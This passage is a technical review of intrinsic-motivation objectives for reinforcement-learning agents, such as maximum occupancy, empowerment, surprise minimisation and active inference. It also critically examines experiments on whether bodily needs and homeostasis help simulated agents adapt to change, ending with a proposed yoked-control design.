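The first term is the surprise of the action a under the agent's own policy, π. The second is the surprise of the next state, s′, given that action. The weight α is positive, and β is zero or more. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, discounted by γ as before.

This reward depends on the agent's own habits. With α = 1 and β = 0, a robot that always turns left at the crossing earns nothing for turning left, while a robot that chooses evenly among the four exits earns 1.39 each time. Averaging turns the surprises into entropies, so the value of a state s is

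V(s) = the expected total of γᵗ[αH(A|sₜ) + βH(S′|sₜ, aₜ)], starting from s

Here H(A|s) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state s, and H(S′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state after action a.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, −ln p is the only measure of occupancy that falls as the probability p rises, changes smoothly and adds up over successive steps. For example, two steps with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 have a joint probability of 1/8, and their measures add up to that of the joint probability, since ln 2 + ln 4 = ln 8.

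The best policy comes from working out what each action leads to:

Q(s, a) = βH(S′|s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a)V(s′)

The value equation combines these quantities over all the actions available in s:

V(s) = α ln Σ exp[Q(s, a)/α]

The probability of each action is its share of the same sum:

π(a|s) = exp[Q(s, a)/α] / Σ exp[Q(s, b)/α], with b running over the available actions

This last formula is a softmax, which gives exponentially more probability to actions with better prospects but never gives an available action zero probability. The value equation has V on both sides, so a program solves it by starting with a guess and applying the equation repeatedly. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure always converges to the same answer. Dividing the equation by α shows that the policy depends only on the ratio of β to α, so the size of α doesn't affect the policy when β = 0.

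### Why avoiding death takes foresight

Let α = 1 and β = 0, and suppose the parcel robot always has four actions. Three are safe and leave its situation unchanged. The fourth sends it down a lift shaft, where its only remaining "action" is to lie still forever. Lying still has no entropy, so the value of being at the bottom of the shaft is 0. The value of being alive satisfies

V = ln(3e^(γV) + 1)

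and the chance of choosing the shaft is 1/(3e^(γV) + 1), which equals e^(−V).

| γ | Value of being alive | Chance of the fatal action at each step | Average number of steps until death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 9% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10.99 | 0.002% | about 59,000 |

Including the fatal action adds at most ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29 to the robot's immediate variety but eliminates all its later variety. At γ = 0, later variety has no weight, so the robot is as likely to jump as to take any other action, whereas at γ = 0.9 it almost never jumps. The robot therefore needs foresight to avoid death, even though the objective contains no reward for survival.

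The robot's behaviour also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer splits each safe action into a fast and a slow version, there are six safe actions and one fatal one. At γ = 0.5, the chance of jumping then falls from 9% to 2.6%, although neither the shaft nor the robot's body has changed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that their agent also behaved differently when they gave it nine actions in every living state, instead of fewer next to walls. They also tried scoring each choice relative to choosing evenly among the available actions. Under that scoring, a dead agent with one option does as well as a living agent that chooses evenly among nine, and their agent soon died. A designer who uses occupancy doesn't have to choose a set point, but still has to choose a list of actions, including the rule that a dead agent has only one.

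### What occupancy-maximising agents do

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in five simulated settings. In the four where the agent could die, they used α = 1 and β = 0 except when studying noise. They compared the occupancy agent mainly with one that received a reward of 1 for each step it survived. They usually made the second agent less predictable by having it act at random some of the time, often enough that both agents lived about equally long.

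The first setting was a grid of four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. The agents could move in eight directions or stay put, and they lost one unit of energy per step. The occupancy agent built up its energy and then travelled through all four rooms. Over 50,000 steps it visited every location, except when each meal supplied little energy. The survival-rewarded agent, which also received a tiny bonus for food, spent most of its time near one food source, even though 45% of its actions were random. An agent that moved entirely at random starved early.

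The occupancy agent behaved less randomly when its energy was low, heading for food with almost no variation. It also ate more often when the researchers gave it a smaller energy store, as an agent rewarded for eating might.

In the second setting, a mouse shared an arena with a cat. The mouse had a home that the cat could not enter, but the only food was outside, beyond an obstacle. The occupancy mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle and then reached the unguarded food. It circled clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the survival-rewarded mouse's circuits were clockwise. When the occupancy mouse had plenty of energy, it fled from the cat, but when it was close to starvation, it risked being caught.

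The third setting was a standard control problem, a cart on a track with a hinged pole on top. The agent "died" if the cart reached either end or the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees. The survival-rewarded agent held the pole nearly upright, the safest position. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side across a wide range of angles, which the researchers compare to dancing. When they added random actions to the survival-rewarded agent until its lifespan matched the occupancy agent's, it still showed little of this variety.

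The fourth setting used a simulated four-legged robot that died if its torso dropped too low or rose too high. The occupancy robot learned to balance and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. The survival-rewarded robot hardly moved for long periods. When the researchers added an energy store and a food source, the occupancy robot went straight to the food and then wandered. It arrived much sooner than the five survival-rewarded robots, even after the researchers excluded one that often failed to arrive.

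These results show that an agent can seek food, flee and balance without a reward for any of them. They are weaker evidence that occupancy works better than reward, because staying in a safe spot was a good solution for the agents rewarded for survival. With β = 0, the objective is also identical to that of an existing method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, with the task reward set to zero.

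The experiments do not test generalisation. In the rooms, the arena and the cart problem, the policy was computed from the exact rules of the simulated world before the agent took a step. The four-legged robot learned from experience, but the researchers tested it under the same conditions in which it had trained. The agents could die, but they were not embodied in the strong sense, because hunger did not impair their senses or weaken their limbs.

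### Noise is varied too

When β is above 0, an agent also values unpredictable results. Suppose one action always leads to the same state, another leads to either of two states with equal probability, and all three states offer the same future. The agent chooses the uncertain action 2^(β/α) times as often as the certain one, which is twice as often when α and β are equal.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this preference by making one of the four rooms noisy. Whatever the agent did there, it moved to a random neighbouring location. The larger β was, the more time the agent spent in that room, much as a curious agent that seeks unpredictable images may become stuck in front of a television showing static. A larger γ reduced the attraction, because an agent that cannot control its movements cannot reliably reach food. In the cart problem, making half the track unreliable attracted agents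 with a high β, and for some settings this shortened their lives considerably. (In the fifth setting, where nothing could die, a positive β gave an agent a reason to let a pet roam, which bears on helping others.)

An agent can also keep its future varied without learning all it could about its surroundings. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) constructed a five-state world in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. Among policies that depend only on the current state, every policy that maximises occupancy with α = β = 1 takes that action only one time in three. They designed this world to expose the failure, so it does not indicate how common the failure is, but it does undermine the inference that an agent that preserves its options will also build causal models.

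### Empowerment

Empowerment rewards control over outcomes as well as their variety. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out their definition, in which A is a sequence of actions and O is what the agent observes afterwards:

Empowerment = the maximum of [H(O) − H(O|A)] over all ways of choosing A

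The quantity in brackets is the mutual information between actions and observations. H(O) is large when the agent can bring about many different observations, and H(O|A) is small when each action sequence has a predictable result. The maximum describes what the agent could do from its present position, regardless of what it actually does.

If the parcel robot has four moves that lead to four distinguishable places, its one-step empowerment is ln 4, or 1.39. In a dead end where its moves lead to only two places, empowerment is ln 2, or 0.69. In a noisy room where its moves have no effect on where it lands, empowerment is 0 however widely it travels. It is also 0 when the battery is flat. Setting β below 0 in the occupancy objective approximates empowerment, because the agent then values varied actions with predictable results.

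Rewarding an agent for control does not guarantee that it will learn either. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In one, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then switches off. In the other, the display stays on and the agent can change it by pressing buttons. An agent rewarded for its empowerment always chooses the display, because it can control the display but not the alarm.

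Researchers disagree about whether empowerment leads to varied behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that it narrows behaviour. Their empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead in the four rooms, alternated between the middle of a room and the food. In the cart problem, it kept the pole nearly upright, where a small push can tip it either way. Kiefer emphasises that the definition of empowerment rewards an agent for keeping its options open, and argues that high entropy in the agent's choice of actions follows from the framework.

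The disagreement is partly about two different sets of actions. The definition measures the agent's options by considering a varied set of imaginary action sequences. In the experiments, the agent then moved to the neighbouring state with the highest score. An agent can have many options without using them, like a robot that stands forever at a busy crossing.

The narrow behaviour also has a practical cause. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) likewise found that an empowerment agent stayed near one food source. But the other source was eight moves away, and the agent looked only five moves ahead. Looking ten moves ahead would have brought the other source within range, but increased the number of action sequences to check from 3,125 to almost 10 million.

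### Causal entropic forces

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a related idea in physical terms. They added a force that pushes a system in the direction that most quickly increases the entropy of all the paths it might follow over a fixed period. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which extended the idea to groups, describes the force as driving a system towards states with more available future paths. It reports that the force made a range of systems behave in apparently intelligent ways. The 2013 examples included balancing a pole, solving a puzzle with a tool and cooperating.

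Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force in these examples should be zero. Kappen treated each path as a series of small steps, each with random noise added. The entropy of a path is then the sum of the entropies of its steps, and the entropy of a step depends only on the amount of noise. If the noise is the same everywhere, the total is the same from every starting point, so no force pushes the system in any direction. Kappen argued that elastic walls do not change this, because a path that bounces off a wall is the mirror image of one that continues past it.

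Kappen allowed that unobserved variables might explain the tool and cooperation examples, though not the simpler ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer did not mention needing such variables. In continuous time the path entropy becomes infinite, and fixing the definition requires a reference motion that they did not specify. Canessa's *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces* (2013) also called their claim about the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

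Kappen's other exception, the most relevant to mortal agents, is an environment whose walls absorb whatever hits them. Path entropy then does depend on the starting point, and any interesting behaviour comes from the walls. The maximum occupancy principle relies on this kind of difference, since its agents can die and have fewer actions in some places than in others. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that their agent would wander at random in open, uniform space, and they consider internal energy and terminal states critical to the behaviour they observed.

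### Minimising surprise

Some researchers reward agents for the opposite of variety. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, start from the observation that living things work hard to keep their surroundings orderly. Their agent keeps a running estimate, p, of how likely each state is, based on the states it has visited in the current round. Its reward for reaching state s is

r = ln p(s)

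The reward is the negative of surprise, so the agent receives more reward in familiar states. It can increase its later rewards by going through a short period of surprise to reach somewhere stable, as a person does by going out in bad weather to build a shelter.

Berseth and colleagues tested the method in worlds that become disorderly on their own. In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears complete rows. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching an agent trained with a penalty for losing. Two novelty-seeking agents piled up increasingly unusual patterns of blocks, and their scores fell. In scenes from the game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to dodge fireballs. In a cliff simulation, it learned to brace a humanoid at the edge, while the novelty-seeking agents jumped off.

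The obvious objection to minimising surprise is that the least surprising place may be a dark, empty room. Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem. A parcel robot with this goal could stay in a cupboard and never deliver anything. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may trivially find a low-entropy policy in static environments. They expected the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens until the player acts.

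A body that runs down offers a partial solution, because the robot's charge keeps changing even in a dark cupboard. A robot whose estimate p covers battery charge would have a reason to come out and recharge. But the designer has to include that variable, and Berseth and colleagues say that the choice of what the agent observes strongly influences its behaviour. Surprise minimisation can also work alongside novelty seeking. An agent that only minimised surprise did not develop a good walking gait on a treadmill, but it did when the researchers added a reward for novelty, which helped it find better ways of staying stable.

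Active inference, which grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, answers the dark-room problem with built-in preferences. The designer specifies how likely the agent should "expect" each outcome to be, with preferred outcomes made likely. An agent that expects to be well fed finds hunger surprising however familiar it becomes. To choose among plans, the agent minimises expected free energy, G, which Kiefer writes for each future step as

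G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the predicted outcomes differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the agent's observations in the states it expects to reach, so it is high where observations reveal little. The parcel robot would avoid plans likely to drain its battery and plans that took it through unlit corridors where its camera could not tell an open door from a closed one.

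Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, for a standard version of G in a fully observable world, the best policy always picks the same action in a given situation at a given time, except when actions tie. If each action has only one possible result and the agent prefers all living states equally, then over a long horizon it behaves like an agent that receives a reward for staying alive. Kiefer replies that full observability makes the ambiguity term useless, so the experiments omit the problem active inference was meant to solve. A broader version also maximises the entropy of the agent's choice of plan, which would make its behaviour more varied.

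### How the objectives fit together

Some of these agents maximise entropy and others minimise it. Kiefer resolves much of this apparent conflict by treating occupancy, empowerment and active inference as forms of constrained entropy maximisation. In each case the agent keeps something as varied as it can within a limit. The objectives differ in what the agent keeps varied and where the limit comes from.

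| Objective | What stays varied | What limits the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Actions, and also their results if β is above 0 | Death, which ends all later variety |
| Empowerment | The outcomes the agent could bring about | Each action must have a predictable result |
| Active inference | Predicted states and, in broader versions, plans | Outcomes must match preferences, and observations must be informative |

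Over a few steps, an occupancy agent can also look like an agent that minimises surprise. When it is hungry, it walks straight to the food, with almost no entropy in its actions, because eating allows more entropy later.

Kiefer thinks that occupancy maximisation needs a built-in constraint. The experiments treat death as a state in which nothing varies, but physically, a dead body decays and its matter disperses, so death increases entropy. Kiefer argues that death should therefore attract an occupancy-maximising agent unless the model already separates the agent from its environment.

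The strength of this objection depends on which entropy the agent values. At β = 0, the agent values only the variety of its own actions, and a smashed robot takes no actions. At higher values of β, a smashed robot could score well if the designer's description of the state included every fragment's position. In both cases, the apparent survival instinct depends on how the designer defines actions and states, much as the lift-shaft example depended on the list of actions.

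### Two food sources and hidden information

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed part of Kiefer's objection by comparing the objectives in a world the agents could not fully observe. Moreno-Bote also helped propose the maximum occupancy principle. The world was a five-by-five grid with two food sources in opposite corners. In the main comparison, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling. An agent could tell whether a source was full only by standing on it. Elsewhere it relied on a belief, a probability that it updated from its last visit. Each step used one unit of energy, each meal supplied 15, and the agent could store at most 30.

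The occupancy agent again used β = 0. It roamed between the sources when it had more than about 15 units of energy and went to find food when it had less. The active inference agent also became less random as its energy fell, but a separate setting, d, controlled how strictly it followed its best plan. Its choices varied freely at low values of d and were almost fixed at high values.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made their closest comparison at d = 0.8, where the two agents lived for similar lengths of time and chose their actions with similar randomness.

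| Measure | Maximum occupancy | Active inference (d = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

Similar randomness in individual actions can therefore produce different patterns of movement. An agent that takes a random step and then returns to its food explores much less than one that crosses the whole grid. The active inference agent travelled between the sources less often than the occupancy agent at every value of d.

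The active inference agent's average lifespan rose from 539 steps at d = 0.5 to 4,883 at d = 10. At the highest setting, it far outlived the occupancy agent but stayed on a single food source 99.8% of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that the occupancy agent both explores and survives, whereas active inference trades one for the other. That is fair when the agents' lifespans are similar, but a designer who cared only about keeping the agent alive would choose active inference with a high d.

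The comparison also depends on the penalty for death. To be consistent with the active inference agent's other preferences, the penalty would have had to be about 1,382. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used 100, because the larger penalty made the agent live much longer but kept it to a much smaller part of the grid. They describe the occupancy agent as having no parameter to tune, although its behaviour depends on γ and its list of actions.

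Both agents knew the probabilities with which food appeared and disappeared, so this experiment, like the earlier ones, does not test generalisation. Regular trips to both corners could become valuable if one food source failed permanently without warning. An agent that had settled beside that source would have to cross the grid on its remaining energy, but neither agent faced that situation.

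## Whether bodily needs help an agent cope with change

If one of those food sources failed for good, the agent beside it would soon notice its energy falling. Researchers who expect bodily needs to make agents adaptable propose that a worsening internal state like this can show that old habits have failed and trigger new learning. They add that a need keeps its meaning even when everything outside the agent changes.

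Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, call internal states a "universal and valuable context". These states are universal because the agent can sense them anywhere, and valuable because its reward depends on them. When the parcel robot moves to a new building, its memorised routes become useless and its camera shows unfamiliar corridors, but a charge of 10% still means the same.

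The battery gauge could help the robot adapt, because the robot can still judge how well it is doing. But the gauge does not show where the new charger is, so it does not help the robot find the charger before its first battery runs out, as out-of-distribution generalisation would require. A reward for parcels also lets a robot judge its performance, so bodily signals have the clearest advantage where that reward disappears. Designers often compute a reward only during training, whereas a battery gauge keeps working after the robot is put to work.

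### Ashby's homeostat and a robot with swapped sensors

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, held that an organism survives as long as its "essential variables", such as body temperature, stay within bounds. In 1948 he built a machine based on this idea, which he called the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting needle whose position represented one essential variable. Electric currents let every needle push on the others. A needle that swung too far from the centre and stayed there acted as an alarm, making a switch in its unit jump to a new random setting. This changed how the unit responded to the others. The jumps continued until the machine happened on a combination that held all four needles steady.

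Ashby could reverse part of the wiring or fasten two needles together, and the homeostat would search again until it was stable, although nobody had programmed a response to these changes. But the alarm did not indicate which settings to change. Each unit had 25 settings, so the four units had 390,625 combinations, and a machine with ten units would have about 95 trillion. Even if many combinations work, blind search becomes impractical in a large machine unless its parts can settle separately.

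Ezequiel Di Paolo applied the idea to a simulated robot in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000). The robot had two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network. Each artificial neuron had a preferred range of activity. Its connections stayed fixed while its activity was within that range and began to change when its activity left it. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select networks that steered the robot towards lights and kept their neurons' activity within range.

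Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, a change no robot had experienced during evolution. At first the robot turned away from lights. Its neurons left their preferred ranges, its connections changed, and after a long period it approached lights again. People who wear goggles that invert their view go through a similar process. The robot adapted to the swap but did not generalise to it, since it failed at first and recovered with experience.

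Joel Lehman and colleagues argue in *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning neglects changes that nobody foresaw. Its standard methods prepare an agent for situations whose probabilities the designer can describe or sample, but offer much less for "unknown unknowns", which nobody could list in advance. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty that cannot be quantified. Lehman and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with biological evolution, which has produced species that thrive in places their ancestors never encountered.

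Their contrast suggests that animals may cope with change because unforeseen events have been removing fragile lineages for billions of years, rather than because each animal can feel hungry. Death matters in both explanations, but an individual learns nothing from dying, so evolution's success does not imply that the threat of death improves learning within one lifetime.

### A classifier that depends on what it classifies

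Di Paolo's robot could not starve, so it did not need light. Losing the lights disturbed its neurons only because evolution had selected for both light-seeking and stable neural activity. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) objected that earlier designers had labelled arbitrary values "homeostatic" without exposing the system to the consequences of its own activity. Man and Damasio had called for vulnerable machines in 2019, and in this paper they tried to make one in software.

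The experiment used an ordinary neural network for classifying images, with two hidden layers of 80 and 60 units. It learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and in separate runs from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Unusually, the images could change the network's learning rate, which sets how strongly it changes its connections after each example. The network could "ingest" a digit and take on its effect, or reject it. The digits 5 to 9 could raise the learning rate, and the digits 0 to 4 could lower it.

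The learning rate started at 0.005. Once every 100 images, the network went through this procedure:

1. It classified the current image. An answer of 5 or more was an offer to raise the rate by 0.0005, and a lower answer was an offer to reduce it by the same amount.
2. It ran two trials on up to 100 recent images and their correct labels, one at its present rate and one at the rate on offer. In each trial it learned from the images once and then classified them again.
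3. It adopted the new rate if that trial gave the higher accuracy.

The researchers created change by swapping labels. After a swap of 0 and 9, for example, every picture of a 0 counted as a 9 and vice versa, so pictures that used to lower the learning rate now raised it. The swaps changed only how the pictures related to their labels, which researchers call concept shift. The number of swaps ranged from none to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500, a swap came every 100 images.

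Man and colleagues ran 20 replicates of this network and of two controls, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate wandered at random. From zero to about 10 swaps per epoch, the constant rate gave the highest accuracy and the self-regulating network did only slightly worse. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance (10% for ten classes), while the self-regulating network kept improving. The wandering rate drifted upwards and gave erratic results.

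The learning rate probably explains most of this. At 500 swaps per epoch, the network is trained on roughly ten examples of each digit before the next swap. At a low rate, ten examples barely change the network, so it averages over many contradictory labellings. At a high rate, it quickly forgets the old labels, which hurts when labels are stable but helps when they keep changing.

The self-regulating network was better at raising its rate than at lowering it. When the researchers alternated calm and stormy periods, it raised its rate quickly in the storms and then mostly kept it high, which may explain its weaker performance in later calm periods. The constant-rate network's performance collapsed in every storm and recovered fully afterwards. The self-regulating network still performed better on average over the whole cycle.

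### Vulnerability or a well-chosen learning rate

Man and colleagues conclude that making a learner vulnerable brings benefits under certain conditions. But their network had another advantage over both controls, because it chose its learning rate by testing it on recent, correctly labelled images. A more demanding control would have no needs and nothing to ingest, but would choose at random whether to try a higher or lower rate and then apply the same test.

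The procedure Man and colleagues printed is already close to this control. Half of the digits raise the rate and half lower it, so drawing a digit is much like tossing a coin. The procedure also applies the effect of the digit the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. If the network mistakes a 3 for an 8, it tests a higher rate, and if it accepts that rate, its rate rises. Man and colleagues compare the network to a drinker who has to tell coffee from beer. In the printed procedure, anything the drinker takes for coffee has the effect of coffee, so mistaking a digit does no harm in itself.

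The network is not mortal either. Its learning rate does not drift and no rate is fatal, so a network that rejected every digit would keep a learning rate of 0.005 indefinitely and be identical to the constant-rate control. In Christov-Moore and colleagues' terms, the network has some sensitivity, because its surroundings can alter how it learns, but it has no terminal state to avoid.

The task also could not have tested generalisation. A picture of a 0 looks the same after a swap, so a learner cannot know its new label until it is given one, and the researchers supplied the new labels throughout. They acknowledge that they reused the same images in every epoch and did not compare their method with Adam, a common algorithm that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically. The gain at 500 swaps is good evidence for letting a learner adjust its own learning rate, but it does not show that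 the learner must have needs.

In a later experiment, *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart and gave it a "stress" signal unrelated to a body. Stress rose whenever events turned out worse than the agent had predicted, and it could increase the learning rate to six times its base value. After 500 attempts, Tiwari raised the simulated gravity from 9.8 to 30 and doubled the pole's mass. The agent failed at first but recovered within about 50 attempts, whereas a standard agent never recovered. A version in which stress had no effect on the learning rate failed too.

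The comparison was unfair to the standard agent, because its learning rate had decayed to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed, while the stressed agent's rate rose to about 0.0018, 180 times as high. Stress also stayed high after the recovery, so the agent was in effect learning at a constant high rate from then on. Tiwari did not report the obvious control, an ordinary agent with that rate from the start. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile, such as a recovery time of more than 800 attempts for another agent when only 500 attempts followed the change. If the result holds up, it weakens the case for bodies, since the stress signal responds to failure at the task and not to any bodily need.

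### Whether a hungry agent should explore

An alarm is useful only if it leads to the right response, and researchers disagree about what that is. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent under stress to rely less on its habits and explore. Lee and colleagues draw on animal studies that show the opposite, in which hungry animals exploit the food sources they know and well-fed ones explore. The occupancy-maximising agents in the four rooms also headed straight for food when their energy ran low.

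Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, allows for both responses in one formula:

π(a|s, v) ∝ exp[Q(s, a)/τ(v)]

Here v is the agent's internal condition, Q is the value it expects from action a, and τ (tau) is a "temperature" that depends on v. The lower the temperature, the more strongly the agent favours the action it rates highest. Suppose the parcel robot gives its usual route to the charger a value of 1 and an unfamiliar corridor a value of 0. At τ = 1, it takes the usual route 73% of the time. If a low battery reduces τ to 0.5, it does so 88% of the time, and if a low battery increases τ to 2, 62% of the time. Candia-Rivera cites biological precedents for both effects, so the designer has to decide whether a low battery should raise or lower τ.

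When its battery is low, a robot should take its usual route to the charger unless the charger has gone, in which case it should search. It therefore has to distinguish a low battery from an *unexpectedly* low one. Its charge always falls over a long shift, but if it is still falling after the robot has docked, something has changed.

Yoshida's agents with three food dispensers had to distinguish bad luck from a real change, because even the right dispenser failed one time in ten and the food moved about once in a hundred steps. If an agent has just eaten and keeps trying the same dispenser, the probability that the food has moved is about 9% after one miss, 53% after two in a row and 92% after three. Every miss lowers the agent's energy by the same amount, whatever the cause, so the agent needs a memory of recent attempts to tell the two apart.

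This fits the success of the agents that had a memory and also saw their last action. Yoshida froze the networks' weights in the test trials, so those agents coped by remembering what had happened rather than by further training. A trial could last 2,000 steps, long enough for the food to move about 20 times. It is unclear how much the memory itself contributed, because Yoshida says only that the unsuccessful agent lacked information about its last action.

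The agents with a memory could tell from their energy readings whether their last attempt had got them food, since energy rose by 0.07 in a step with a meal and fell by 0.05 in a step without one. A bodily signal can thus replace an explicit reward signal, though the agents learned more slowly from it. The food moved during training as it did in the tests, so Yoshida's experiment shows that agents can learn to handle a kind of change they have met in training.

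### Unfamiliar tests in a virtual world

Sungwoo Lee, Jungmin Lee and colleagues built a harder test in *EVAAA* (2025), a three-dimensional virtual world where an agent has to keep its satiation, hydration, body temperature and damage within bounds. The agent has first-person vision, simulated smell, temperature sensing and collision detection. Its reward comes entirely from its internal state.

Training has four levels. The first is an open field with food and water. The second adds obstacles, such as bonfires and rocks, and landmarks that show where resources are. The third adds partial walls, and in its harder version the food appears in a different region each time. The fourth adds a predator and a day-night cycle. Seven tests then put the agent in situations it did not meet in training. In one, it must choose between food and water depending on which it needs more. In another, it must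 decide whether a resource is worth the risk of damage.

The researchers trained agents with three standard learning algorithms. DQN and PPO, which do not build a model of the world, learned to survive only in the easiest version of the first level. DreamerV3, which builds one and plans with it, survived longest at every level, but it too did much worse beyond the level where the food moved. It also did best on the unseen tests, although training on harder levels did not reliably improve its results. Eight people who attempted the same tasks almost always succeeded.

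These agents had identical bodies, needs and rewards, so the differences between them came from their learning algorithms. Newer algorithms may well do better, but the needs would not explain that improvement either. The results are strong evidence that needs of this kind are not sufficient for generalisation. They do not show whether having such needs improves generalisation, because the researchers did not train a comparable agent without them.

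Another experiment removed the agents' senses one at a time. Agents that could no longer sense their internal variables failed completely, but they still had bodies to look after and received rewards for doing so. The experiment therefore shows that an agent with needs has to be able to sense them. It does not show that needs make an agent more capable.

In a maze test, some agents that had trained with moving food let themselves die when they could not find any, because the program would then restart them. Their deaths were nominal in the sense that Christov-Moore and colleagues describe in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). An agent has less reason to learn to survive a difficult situation if dying and restarting is easier.

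On 26 August 2026, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper by Lee, Oh and colleagues on the framework behind this test world. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release about the paper, gives the example of a robot that learns to put less stress on a damaged part and to avoid routes where it has collided with something. Lee says in the release that the team plans to study how bodily damage changes an agent's attention and planning. This work would bring the agents closer to embodiment in the strong sense, in which the environment can alter the decision-making process.

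The 2023 version of the paper argues its case without experiments. In it, Lee and colleagues suggest a way to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. The network could use its internal state as a stable context to select which of its parts to use and change. What the parcel robot learned while searching for power would then be less likely to overwrite what it had learned about delivering parcels.

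The stability of internal states is also a limitation here. A 10% charge registers the same way in every building, so the network cannot use it to identify the building, and it would not stop the route to the new charger from overwriting the route to the old one. To keep both routes, the robot needs a signal that changes with its surroundings.

### Attention to the most urgent need

Animals cannot monitor every need equally well. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent should divide a limited capacity to sense its own body. The active inference agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two food tiles and two water tiles, and could die of hunger or thirst. A sense of suffocation built up while it stood on water, which discouraged it from staying there. A fourth internal signal carried no information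 and served as a control.

A uniform version of the agent read each of the four signals correctly 65% of the time. A selective version read the signal for the need it estimated to be most urgent correctly 90% of the time, and the other three about 57% of the time, so total accuracy was the same. Each version ran 32 times on each of 11 layouts, with 100 trials per run. The selective agent survived all 60 steps in 41% of trials, compared with 20% for the uniform agent. An agent that concentrated on its *least* urgent need did worse than the uniform agent, so uneven attention does not help by itself. Even an agent given the true rules of its world survived only about 66% of the time.

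Grimbly and colleagues wrote the rule that directs attention to the most urgent need, rather than having the agent learn it. On easy layouts, where hunger was usually the most urgent need, an agent that always focused on hunger did equally well. But when hunger and thirst alternated as the most urgent need, following the rule raised survival by 23.5 percentage points over always focusing on hunger.

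The researchers also made the world unreliable. Each time the agent stepped onto a food tile, the food could turn to poison for the rest of the trial. When the chance of this was 2%, the selective agent survived 56% of trials and the even-handed agent 22%. When it was 10%, they survived 8% and 4%. The selective agent stayed roughly twice as likely to survive, but neither coped well with frequent change. Both agents had the same needs and learned about their world while the food was already turning to poison. The experiment therefore compares two ways of monitoring a body and does not show whether having a body to monitor helps.

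### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares an agent with bodily needs to a matched agent without them in conditions new to both. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance for such a test by distinguishing five things that can change: where the agent starts, what it observes, how its policy turns into actions, how the world responds, and what earns reward. The ranking of learning methods varied with what had changed, so an agent that copes with moved food may not cope with a faulty camera. None of the studies mapped in the paper had changed how agents observe or how their policies turn into actions. Embodiment in the strong sense exposes an agent to both kinds of change.

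Giving two agents the same architecture, amount of training data and computing power would be fairly easy, but vulnerability also changes what an agent experiences in training. Suppose a low battery dims the parcel robot's camera. The robot trains on both bright and dim images, and this variety could teach it to cope with unfamiliar lighting even if the dimming were unrelated to its needs.

Experimental psychologists handle a similar problem with yoked controls, in which one animal receives exactly the events that another animal's behaviour brings about. The same method would work with four copies of the robot. All four would sense their charge and earn rewards for parcels, and each robot's round would end if its battery went flat.

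| Copy | Extra reward for keeping its charge up | When its camera dims and its processor slows |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | Never |
| Needy | Yes | Never |
| Yoked | Yes | Whenever this happens to the vulnerable copy |
| Vulnerable | Yes | When its own charge is low |

Any difference between the plain and needy copies would show the effect of the bodily reward. If the yoked copy did better than the needy one, the variety of its training conditions would probably explain it. Only an advantage of the vulnerable copy over the yoked one would suggest that it matters whether damage depends on how well the robot looks after itself.

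The experimenter would then move all four to buildings where the charger is in an unfamiliar kind of place. Their success on the first battery with learning switched off would measure generalisation, and their recovery after learning is switched back on would measure adaptation. Other trials could swap the robot's cameras or corrupt part of its policy.

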